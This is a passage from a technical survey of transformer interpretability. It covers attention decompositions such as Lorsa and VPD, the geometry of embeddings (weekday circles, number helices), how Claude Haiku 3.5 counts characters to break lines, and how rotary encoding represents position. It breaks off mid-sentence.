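In an automated test on Pythia, Lorsa's heads were about as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features, doing better in 6 comparisons, worse in 3 and tying in 15. Most of the heads were never active, so most of the computation was wasted. Lorsa's errors were similar in size and direction to those of autoencoders trained on the same layer, so both methods seem to miss the same part of the attention layer's output. He and colleagues could not find small heads that combine through queries or keys, as the two heads of an induction circuit do.

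Luger and colleagues also object that Lorsa, multi-token transcoders and autoencoders trained on attention outputs all use value circuits of rank one, so they must split a broad behaviour such as copying into many narrow features. A separate induction head for "you", for example, may be an artifact of the method.

Other work splits up only the attention score. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traces the signals that heads in GPT-2 send each other in the indirect-object task. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space that queries and keys share into small subspaces, each with a meaning that can be named, such as a semantic category. A head's score is high when the query and the key align within one of these subspaces.

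| Method | What it reconstructs | What remains | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token transcoder | One layer's output, using the original attention patterns | Why the model attends where it does | 18 layers |
| Value autoencoder | Value vectors of one or two layers | Where the values go and why | 18 layers |
| QK and OV attributions | One score or head output, exactly, with an error term | The content of the error term, and competition in the softmax | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
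| Lorsa | Each attention layer's output, one layer at a time | Errors shared with autoencoders, and large shared QK circuits | Llama 3.1 8B |
| VPD | The whole model's predictions, from its weights | A loss 0.23 to 0.31 higher with unimportant pieces removed, and failure under strong adversarial removal | 67 million parameters |

### How many behaviours cross heads

The methods differ widely in how many of their learned components span several of the original heads. He et al. found that about 25% of Lorsa's small heads correspond to several original heads, while Bushnaq et al. found no VPD query or key piece confined to a single head. Part of the difference comes from how pieces are counted. A VPD piece counts as spanning heads if it has any substantial weight in a second head, and nothing in VPD's training discourages that. Large weights in a head are only weak evidence that the piece does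 anything there, so the removal test for previous-token attention matters more than the overall count.

That test found one behaviour in several heads, but superposition in the strict sense, for which Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term, requires more behaviours than heads. Jermyn and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had become more confident that superposition occurs across both heads and layers. A year later, Luger and colleagues, a group at the same company that included Jermyn, wrote that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. They would accept as an example a behaviour that makes no sense in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together.

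They also propose an easier test, which is to find weights for three separate heads, one for each of the line-width head's behaviours, and show that the three together reproduce the original head.

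## Measuring the geometry of embeddings and inner representations

An OV circuit is a linear map, so its effect depends on the arrangement of the vectors it reads. Suppose the vectors for the seven days of the week lie on a circle with centre c, in the plane of two directions u and v:

x(θ) = c + cos θ u + sin θ v

The circuit then writes

W_OV x(θ) = W_OV c + cos θ W_OV u + sin θ W_OV v

Because the seven days lie on a circle, three output vectors are enough to describe the head's effect on all of them, instead of seven. The outputs lie on an ellipse, or on a straight segment if W_OV flattens the plane. Since W_OV is a linear map, it can stretch, turn or flatten an arrangement, but it can't bend a straight line into a curve.

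The embeddings of the five-token memorisation model lie on a circle, which is easy to draw. Muse Glimmer 30B has 202,048 token vectors in 6,656 dimensions, so researchers have to measure their arrangement or look at projections of it.

### How projections mislead

A projection keeps two or three directions and drops the rest, so vectors that are far apart can land on the same spot. The usual method, principal component analysis (PCA), keeps the directions along which the data vary most, but an attention head may use different ones. Other methods bend the data to fit a flat page. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, point out that one popular example, UMAP, always finds a smooth surface and gives no warning when the data don't lie on one.

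In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examine Llama 3.1 8B, whose weekday vectors form a ring. They took about 33,000 excerpts of web text, each ending in a weekday, and projected the model's activations onto the plane of the ring. The points for any one day had a typical spread of 0.65 ring radii, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart, so the data seemed to fill the space between the days.

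They then replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The spread fell to 0.23 radii, and the points separated into seven clusters. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, and the projection had made this look like movement between days.

### Neighbourhoods that models share

Static token embeddings are the easiest vectors to study, and first-layer value circuits act on them directly. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared models of different sizes within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. For 20,000 tokens, they calculated the cosine similarity of every pair in each model, then correlated the results between models. This works even when the models have different embedding dimensions, because it uses only the similarities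 between tokens within each model.

Most pairs of models within a family had high correlations, but the Gemma 2 models did not. The larger Llama 3 models, which have separate embedding and unembedding tables, matched only in their unembeddings. For these models, only the output side of the token table W_U W_OV W_E has a layout that carries over between sizes.

Lee and colleagues also compared each token's immediate surroundings. They approximated its vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, choosing the weights W_ij that minimise

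‖e_i − Σ_j W_ij e_j‖², with Σ_j W_ij = 1

Most tokens had similar weights in different models, including in Gemma 2. A high score requires shared neighbours, but the models' large-scale layouts can still differ. Some tokens scored zero, perhaps because they rarely appeared in training and their vectors stayed random.

A third measure is the number of PCA directions needed to explain 95% of the variation among a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours. In GPT-2 medium, the count was 508 for "56" (whose neighbours are other numbers), 577 for "police" and 635 for the fragment "oit", compared with 611 for a cloud of random points. Lee and colleagues take the low values as evidence that embeddings lie on a lower-dimensional surface, but even "56" needed only 17% fewer directions than the random points.

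### Do tokens lie on a smooth surface?

Robinson and colleagues tested the surface directly by counting the tokens within a distance r of a chosen token. Near a point on a smooth D-dimensional surface, with tokens spread fairly evenly, the count grows in proportion to r^D:

log(count) = D log r + constant

On a flat sheet, for example, doubling the radius includes four times as many points. If the slope D changes sharply as r grows, the test rejects the hypothesis that the points lie on a smooth surface of constant dimension. A second test rejects only if the slope rises with distance. It allows the slope to fall, as it would if each point of a simple surface carried extra small-scale variation.

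| Model | Tokens | Tokens that fail the first test | Median dimension at small radius | Median dimension at larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails. The threshold was also one in a thousand, so unless it allows for the number of tokens tested, chance would produce about 50 failures each in GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 in each of the other two models. The smallest p-values are better evidence because, as Robinson and colleagues report, they account for multiple testing. They range from about 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁷. The estimated dimension also varies widely from token to token, which a single smooth surface would not allow. Under the second test, Pythia had no failures and the other models had between 1 and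 19.

The two groups seem to disagree because they measure different things. A tightly coiled wire has one dimension by the counting method but can extend in many PCA directions. Whether a set of points rules out a smooth surface also depends on how sharply the surface is allowed to curve, because some smooth surface passes through any finite set of points. Robinson and colleagues estimated the allowed curvature by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens.

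They predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will give less stable answers, but leave testing this on actual responses to future work. They also prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities can persist to the output of a generic transformer. Smoothness matters less for a value circuit, because W_OV acts on each token's vector whether or not the points between tokens mean anything.

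The mutually exclusive members of a category, such as breeds of dog, could occupy the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to more corners. According to *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Park and colleagues showed in 2025 that the unembedding encodes hierarchical relations geometrically. Their method covers only single-token concepts, so it can't represent that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. The 2026 paper therefore looks for hierarchies in the intermediate layers, where a model can combine the tokens of a name.

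### Circles for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into two independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way, and dog breeds in the second. A circle splits in neither way, because its two coordinates constrain each other.

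"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped the directions learned by sparse autoencoders by similarity and examined the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, weekdays, months and twentieth-century years each formed a circle in calendar order, and Mistral 7B had circles for weekdays and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

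Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Model | Weekdays, of 49 | Months, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task. In the other two models, the researchers moved the starting day or month to a different point on its circle and replaced everything else in that activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping the whole activation, so the position on the circle is enough for the model to identify the starting day or month.

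Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what is six months after August?" by ordinary addition rather than by moving round the circle. It treats August as 8, calculates 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February.

They showed this by patching activations between month questions and plain sums. When they moved the relevant part of the activation from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Across patches from month questions, it output the predicted number, or that number plus 100, over 60% of the time and never output a month. When they patched from "6+8=" into a month question, the model output February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions.

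The answer is present at the last token by layer 18, but a circle of months doesn't reliably appear there until layers 22 to 25. A group of 28 MLP neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, contributes to the sum for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. So the circle identifies the input, and a separate mechanism does the arithmetic.

Circles can also form without any task that needs them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace them to how often words occur together. If the frequency with which two months co-occur depends only on the interval between them, the table of co-occurrences has eigenvectors that are waves round the year:

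cos(2πkm/12) and sin(2πkm/12), for month m and wave number k

The waves with k = 1 place the months on a circle in calendar order. An embedding that compresses the table keeps its strongest waves, so the months also lie on a circle in the embedding. Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry governs the geometry of word-embedding models and report that the predictions also match large language models. This could explain why GPT-2 has circles it can't calculate with.

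### Helices for numbers

Numbers have several periods at once. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, model the vector for a number a as a combination of nine terms: a itself, plus

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The linear term and the waves together make a generalised helix. Period 2 separates odd from even, and period 10 tracks the last digit.

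To test the fit, they replaced a number's activation with its nine-term reconstruction and measured how much the correct answer's logit recovered. The table gives the best result across all layers of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Full activation | Nine PCA directions | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
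| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix does better than PCA with the same number of dimensions on addition, subtraction and parity, but worse on the other three tasks, so number vectors probably contain other structure too. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, which rules out the possibility that nine flexible terms could fit anything.

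Heads move these helices but mostly don't combine them. If value circuits copy two numbers to the last token, the residual stream there contains cos a + cos b, whereas the answer needs

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The right-hand side contains products, which a linear map can't produce from a sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J a few heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices, and MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b. Patching 20 of the model's 448 heads gave 84% of the effect of patching all of them. In this task, the value circuits account only for moving the helices, even when we have a good description of the input geometry.

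### Seven states or a continuous ring?

A smooth curve through the seven weekday vectors also suggests that the points between them mean something. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), moving activations along such a curve changed the model's predictions smoothly. Engels and colleagues had found that the phrase "very early on Monday" shifts the vector for Monday towards Sunday, as if the ring stored time continuously.

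Gupta and colleagues found that the smooth change depends on intervening close to the output. When they moved layer 2 activations around the ring at a steady rate, predictions hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays. Small disturbances also had the least effect along seven spokes, one through each day.

They could reproduce the time-of-day shifts, but these were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The decisive test used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the representation up to halfway towards the next day on the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it by the same amount outside the plane of the ring, along the direction that separates late from early times, changed the prediction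 by one to two hours.

So the weekday ring stores seven days, and time of day has its own direction. The sensitivity result is less certain, because the logits of weekday names account for part of it. Researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably identifies the activations a model normally produces. Weekdays are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

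### Counting characters in Claude Haiku 3.5

The nearest equivalent to the toy analysis in a large model is a study of line breaks. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict when the next word won't fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 does this, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually put the breaks in the right places.

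The model has to track the number of characters so far in the current line. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A sparse dictionary divided this curve among ten features, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. A linear formula also predicts the count from the residual stream with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), which on its own would suggest that the count lies along one direction.

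A curve folded into six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without great differences in vector length, although some distant counts end up partly aligned. If the 150 counts lay along a single direction instead, some vectors would have to be much longer than others to keep the counts distinguishable, and normalisation would then shrink the differences. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

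The curve also affects the model's behaviour. Removing the six-dimensional subspace containing it greatly changed predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing one count with another in those six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

#### Building the curve from several heads

In the first layer, each important head attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line. Further along, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Leaving out differences between those tokens, head h writes

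a_h W_OV^h n + (1 − a_h) W_OV^h m

where n is the embedding of the line break, m is an average token embedding and a_h is the attention on the line break. As a_h falls from 1 to 0, the output moves along a straight segment. The heads make this switch at different distances from the line break, so their sum moves first in one direction and then in another. In this way, several nearly straight outputs add up to a curve that none of them could produce alone.

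The value circuits roughly estimate the count. A token averages about four characters, so if a head switches away from the line break after about s tokens, its value circuit maps the line break to a count of about 4s. If the head has switched and can spread its attention over r tokens, it writes a count of about 4(s + r). It then corrects the estimate for tokens longer or shorter than average.

Gurnee and colleagues read these circuits from a small version of the token table:

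P W_OV E

The columns of E are average embeddings for tokens of each length, plus one for the line break. The rows of P are 150 probes, which are directions trained to detect each character count. The table has a few thousand entries instead of billions, and its rows and columns have a natural order. The researchers could build this table only once they knew that token length was the relevant input and character count the relevant output.

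Five first-layer heads predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and using 11 heads across the first two layers raises this to 0.97. Second-layer heads also refine the first layer's estimate. A classifier trained on the activations after this stage still had a typical error of five characters.

#### Detecting the end of the line

The model stores the widths of earlier lines at their line breaks, on another curve. To detect the end of the current line, a boundary head compares the two curves. Its query reads the current count i, its key reads the line width k, and its QK circuit rotates one curve relative to the other. On a simple circle, with counts spaced at an angle α, the score would be

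cos(α(k − i − δ))

The score is largest when k − i = δ, that is, when δ characters remain. The head then attends to the earlier line break. The same circuit works for any width because the score depends only on k − i. If i and k each lay on a single direction, the score would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak when the line is nearly full.

A single boundary head gives about the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17, so the model uses several heads with different offsets δ. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but the outputs sum to a two-dimensional curve that separates all the relevant distances.

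Later, the model compares the characters remaining with the length of the predicted next word. These two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, a classifier built from this boundary scored 0.91 at predicting line breaks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to interfere with the model's prediction. On other text, some counting heads attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Of the 180 two-character strings they tested, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction severely were mostly related to code or delimiters.

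#### How much work one behaviour took

The team had first tried probing and patching without a feature dictionary and made little progress. They didn't know that line width and character count were separate quantities, or that the model represented line width only at line breaks. They found where to look by using a dictionary of 10 million features and a graph of one prediction. Even then, dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers could tell them apart only by testing them on specially wrapped text. They say the geometric approach takes a lot of researcher time, and they call the result an existence proof rather than a general recipe.

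The behaviour also suits this approach unusually well. The counting heads are in the first two layers, so they read token embeddings or something close to them. Character count is a known number that a program can vary, whereas most features have no such scale. The researchers relied on features alone for the semantic part of the task, which is predicting the next word.

They also did not study how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, handles uncertainty in its count or deals with words of several tokens. Their description covers only what the heads do for this task, although at least one head also has the unrelated functions that Luger and colleagues found.

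### Predicting geometry from the training data

All these studies started with a trained model and looked for structure. For some artificial data, theory can predict the structure in advance. The data come from a hidden Markov model, a process with a few hidden states that change at random and influence which token comes next. An ideal predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state, called its belief. With three states, each belief is a point in a triangle. After token t, the belief b (a row of probabilities) becomes

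b′ = b T_t / (sum of the entries of b T_t)

where T_t gives the chance of moving between each pair of states while producing t.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that a linear map can recover the geometry of a predictor's beliefs from a trained transformer's activations. For some processes, the set of possible beliefs is a fractal, and the activations have the same shape. These beliefs contain more than the next token's probabilities, since two beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens.

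An attention head can't carry out the exact update, however, because two successive tokens multiply the belief by T_1 T_2, in that order, while a head adds separate contributions from each position. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) changes the equations to respect this limit, giving a partial form of Bayesian inference that works on all positions in parallel. For a family of hidden Markov models, the paper reports that the theory predicts in detail the attention pattern, the embeddings and the vectors that the OV circuits write. The theory explains the value circuit and the geometry together, whereas most studies of large models measure one and then try to interpret the other.

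Researchers have checked separate pieces of this picture in large models. Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues on the geometry of beliefs in language models, including interventions along that geometry. In Gupta and colleagues' own weekday experiments, prompts such as "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" gave activations close to one day's spoke, 21–27% nearer the centre than for a definite day. This is less encouraging for a simple version of the theory, in which the weekday plane stores beliefs linearly and an even split between Monday and Tuesday lies halfway between the two. But the model might store the probabilities in other dimensions, or treat the sentence as describing a timetable rather than uncertainty.

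In the line-breaking study, Gurnee and colleagues found one boundary head, predicted that there must be others to give the output its curvature, and then found them. But they based this prediction on a curve they had already measured in Haiku. Piotrowski and colleagues could derive their prediction from the data because they knew the exact process that had generated it, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

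## How position is represented, and what rotary encoding changes

An analyst always knows each token's exact position, whatever process generated the text. In the two-token model, position vectors appeared in three of the six output terms and six of the eight score terms. Most current models have no position vectors, so they lack those terms, and position enters the computation in less obvious ways.

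### GPT-2's position table

GPT-2 small has a table of 1,024 position vectors, each with 768 numbers. According to the blog post *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, three dimensions hold about 90% of the variation among these vectors, which form a helix within those dimensions. The post plots nine models of the GPT-2 type, and the helix is clear in all but GPT-2 xl. Token embeddings lie mostly outside the three dimensions, so adding a position vector to a token embedding causes little interference between the two.

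The post leaves the reason for the helix open, but the algebra suggests one. Suppose the circular part of position vector p_i is r (cos iω, sin iω), and the QK circuit turns this plane by an angle α. The position-position term of the score is then

r² cos(ω(i − j) − α)

which is largest when i − j = α/ω. One fixed QK circuit can therefore favour tokens a set number of places back, anywhere in the text. If the positions lay on a straight line through the origin, the score would be proportional to i × j and would have no such peak.

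The lengths of the vectors may matter too. If they varied a lot, the divisor in layer normalisation would change with position and rescale the token's content. Gibson (2025) finds that the lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, and suggests that this limits the effects of layer normalisation.

Even GPT-2 doesn't rely on its table of position vectors alone. If we average these vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions share one vector, head 4.11 of GPT-2 small still attends almost exclusively to the previous token. It uses signals from earlier heads that attend to the previous token less precisely. Those heads give higher scores to later positions but a low score to the current token. The causal mask stops a position from attending to anything after it, so the previous token has the highest remaining score.

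A method from 2023 looks for position in every layer. It writes the activation at position t of text c as

h_ct = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + rest_ct

Here μ is the average over all texts and positions, pos_t is the average at position t minus μ, and ctx_c is the average for text c minus μ. In trained transformers, the position parts formed a smooth curve in a few dimensions, often a spiral. The context parts clustered by topic and were nearly at right angles to the position parts. However, averaging removes the identity of individual tokens, which ends up in the remainder, so a head that copies a name would mostly be moving information that this split doesn't explain.

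### One QK matrix for each distance

The helix let GPT-2 approximate a dependence on distance that rotary encoding builds into the attention score. A rotary head groups the coordinates of its queries and keys into pairs, each of which is a plane. It turns the vector in plane m by an angle of ω_m for every step of position. In the original design,

ω_m = 10,000^(−2m/d_h), for m = 0, 1, …, d_h/2 − 1

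The fastest plane turns by one radian (about 57°) per token, and the slowest by roughly one ten-thousandth of a radian.

Let R_i be the matrix that turns every plane by the right amount for position i. Leaving out the division by √d_h, the score is

(R_i W_Q x_i)ᵀ (R_j W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_iᵀ R_j W_K x_j

R_iᵀ turns each plane back by i steps and R_j turns it forward by j steps, so only the difference remains. With δ = i − j as the distance back to the attended token, and R(δ) as the matrix that turns each plane back by δ steps,

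s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R(δ) W_K x_j

The head no longer has a single QK circuit but one matrix, W_Qᵀ R(δ) W_K, for each distance. In a model that can handle 128,000 tokens, that is 128,000 matrices per head. They are closely related, though, because

W_Qᵀ R(δ) W_K = Σ_m [cos(δω_m) C_m + sin(δω_m) S_m]

C_m is the product of the parts of W_Q and W_K that belong to plane m, and S_m is the same product with a 90-degree rotation between the two parts. A head dimension of 128 gives 64 planes, and therefore 128 fixed matrices. Each has rank at most 2, and together they determine the attention scores at every distance.

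The residual stream receives no position vector, so the two-token model becomes shorter:

logits = W_U e_2 + a W_U W_OV e_1 + (1 − a) W_U W_OV e_2

z = e_2ᵀ W_Qᵀ R(1) W_K e_1 − e_2ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K e_2

Rotary encoding reduces the six output terms to three and the eight score terms to two. The value path is simpler, but a first-layer head can no longer copy a position vector that records where the content came from.

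#### One plane with numbers

In this example, a head has a single plane that turns by 60° per token, close to the fastest rate in a real model. Before rotation, every token has the key (2, 0) and the query (1, −1.73). Both vectors have length 2, and the query lies 60° behind the key. The score at distance δ is 4 cos(60°δ − 60°). The table shows a position that can attend to itself and three earlier tokens.

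| Distance back | Angle between query and key | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −60° | 2 | 0.106 |
| 1 | 0° | 4 | 0.785 |
| 2 | 60° | 2 | 0.106 |
| 3 | 120° | −2 | 0.002 |

This is a previous-token head, and it gives the previous token the same score at every position. For instance, the key at position 4 and the query at position 5 both point to 240°, while the key at position 49 and the query at position 50 both point to 60°. In a longer text, the score would return to 4 at distances 7, 13 and so on, so a real head needs planes with other frequencies to tell these distances apart.

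Suppose one kind of token has the key (1, 1.73), which is 60° ahead of the other tokens' keys. For that token the score is 4 cos(60°δ − 120°), which peaks at distance 2. So a token's content can change the distance at which its score peaks, and the score doesn't separate into a content part and a position part.

### How position gets back into the value path

A text that repeats a single token shows what a rotary value circuit can't do. If every x_j equals x, the head writes

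Σ_j a_ij W_OV x = W_OV x

at every position, because the attention weights add up to 1. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that a rotary head can attend unevenly even on such a text, but the unevenness has no effect on what the head writes. Position can reach the residual stream only if the tokens differ.

The simplest way for a head to convey position is to attend to a particular place. A previous-token head writes W_OV x_(i−1), and any later head that reads those output directions receives the previous token's content. The vector has no separate component for "one place back", but its direction indicates which head wrote it, and later heads can use that.

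Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied heads of this kind in Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Some attend 0, 1 or 2 tokens back, and some in Qwen2.5 attend more than 500 tokens back. Before rotation, these heads' queries point nearly the same way for every token, and so do their keys. The score is then approximately a sum of waves in the distance,

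s_ij ≈ Σ_m A_m cos(ω_m δ + φ_m)

with amplitudes A_m and phases φ_m that hardly depend on the text. The patterns persisted when Cheng and colleagues fed the models random tokens. This is good news for reading value circuits, because these heads come close to having the fixed attention patterns that make the value path linear.

#### The causal mask

A model can also infer position from the number of earlier tokens. If a head attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones, each has a weight of 1/n at position n. If the text always begins with the same start marker, the head writes 1/n of the marker's value vector, so the amount falls from 0.1 at position 10 to 0.01 at position 100. Later layers can use this amount as a rough measure of position, although it becomes less precise as the text gets longer.

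A causal transformer can represent position without a position encoding, but it needs the mask. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that without a mask or an encoding, reordering the other tokens leaves the output at a position unchanged, so the model can't use word order. With the mask, each position can attend to a different set of tokens. This makes position information available even before training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) found it in a transformer with random weights and random input vectors, and found more of it as the number of layers grew.

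Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much absolute position affects attention in rotary models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They fitted attention with a separate free value for each distance, then added the two absolute positions and measured how much more variation this explained. The increase was at most 5% for any Llama head, 11% for Qwen and 24% for Mistral. It came overwhelmingly from the first five positions and was small beyond the first 25, which fits the 1/n argument.

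Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask from the trained models to separate its contribution from that of the residual stream. In the first five positions, they attribute 80% of the effect to the mask in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral. These shares are hard to interpret because the paper defines its measure on the scores before the softmax. In the first layer, those scores depend only on the tokens and the distance between them, so removing the mask can't change the scores. Yet about half of the effect disappeared in Mistral's first layer. The figures would make more sense if they described the attention weights after the softmax.

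#### The first token

The first position can attend only to itself, so its activation in every layer depends on the first token alone. Llama and Mistral add a start marker to every text, which makes this activation the same for every text. Many heads give the first token most of their attention, a behaviour known as an attention sink. When such a head has nothing useful to move, it mainly writes a constant vector.

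The attention sink follows the start marker more than the position. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the marker from the first position to the ninth, the strongest sink heads still gave it over 90% of their attention on average. Qwen has no start marker, so its sink heads attend to whichever token comes first. In one head, the first token's identity explained 91% of the variation along the output's main direction. An analyst who finds a large, steady contribution from the first token therefore can't assume it is a constant in every model.

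Ruscio and colleagues trace the whole residual-stream effect to this one activation, but replacing the start marker's embedding in Llama 3.2 3B removed only 40% of the effect in the first five positions. They also ran this test without the mask, which let the first position attend to other tokens, so its activation no longer depended on the first token alone.

#### Counts of words and places

Tokens are often the wrong unit for measuring position in language. "Alexander" might be one token while a rarer name takes three, so "the previous word" isn't a fixed number of tokens back. Models build other counts, such as the character count Claude Haiku 3.5 uses for line breaks. The inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit similarly signal which of two names came first.

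The blog post *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* tested whether GPT-2 small represents a count of words. The prompts had a fixed opening of about 19 tokens, followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. A linear classifier predicted each word's place among the seven from the residual stream after layer 3 at the word's last token. It could often distinguish between places even when the words ended at the same token position, though it did much worse on later words.

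This is weak evidence that GPT-2 counts words. Word number and token position were correlated in the data, so the classifier could partly use position. It could also use the space at the start of a one-token word, since at a given position a shorter last word suggests more words came before it. The post describes a few hours of rough work and doesn't test whether the model uses the count. A better test would be to remove the classifier's directions and check whether any head's attention changes.

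### Which frequencies heads use

A rotary head can use its fast planes to find exact distances and its slow planes to match content almost regardless of distance. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, examined how Gemma 7B uses fast and slow planes. A plane's contribution to an attention score can't exceed the product of the query's and key's lengths in that plane, so they averaged these lengths over ten quotations from Shakespeare.

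The slow planes had the largest lengths in every layer. Fast planes mattered mainly in the first and last layers, especially in heads that attend to the current or previous token. The value vectors, which the model doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern, so the rotation is probably the cause. But the lengths only set an upper limit on how much a plane can contribute to a score, and a plane that adds the same large amount to all of a query's scores has no effect after the softmax.

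One head uses both fast and slow planes. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. Barbero and colleagues suggest that the fast planes detect an apostrophe one place back, while a slow plane makes the head attend to the start marker by default.

They also prove that a head without position encoding can't attend reliably to the previous token, because two copies of the same token give it identical keys. A rotary head can attend to the previous token as sharply as desired. The proof for the head without position encoding applies when the copies have identical vectors, as they do in the first layer. In later layers, earlier heads may already have made the copies different, as they do for head 4.11 of GPT-2 small.

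Slow planes still turn, so content matching breaks down over long enough distances. With the original constant of 10,000 in the frequency formula, the slowest plane makes about two full turns in 128,000 tokens. Barbero and colleagues believe this is why the developers of Llama 3 raised the constant to 500,000. Barbero and colleagues also trained 2-billion-parameter models in which the slowest quarter of the planes didn't turn at all. The table gives perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

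| Encoding | Wikipedia text | Instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| No encoding | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| All planes turn | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Slowest quarter fixed | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest quarter fixed | 4.459 | 6.468 |

Fixing the slowest quarter of the planes did no harm, which supports the idea that they carry content. It also improved results slightly, but the improvement is too small to mean much, and on Wikipedia text even fixing the fastest quarter did slightly better than the standard design.

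Interventions provide more direct evidence of use. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) reports switching off the rotation for two neighbouring groups of frequencies at a time in a trained model with 380 million parameters. Switching off the most damaging pair lowered the average on six retrieval tasks from 27.7% to 21.6% but changed accuracy on common-sense questions by only 0.03 percentage points. The three retrieval tasks that included long prompts lost more than 5 points each, and the other three lost less than 2. Averages over general text could easily miss a dependence this specific.

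Heads also differ in which frequencies they need. *AdaRoPE* (2026) found that a single head trained on synthetic data used only a narrow range of frequencies, and argues for setting frequencies separately for each head. In such a model, a head's frequencies would give an analyst a first indication of the distances over which it works.

### Measuring a head's capacity for position from its weights

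The studies so far need text to run through the model. Bento proposes a number, ρ, that depends only on the weights. It starts from the part of the score matrix that changes with distance:

P(δ) = W_Qᵀ [R(δ) − 1] W_K

where 1 is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Then

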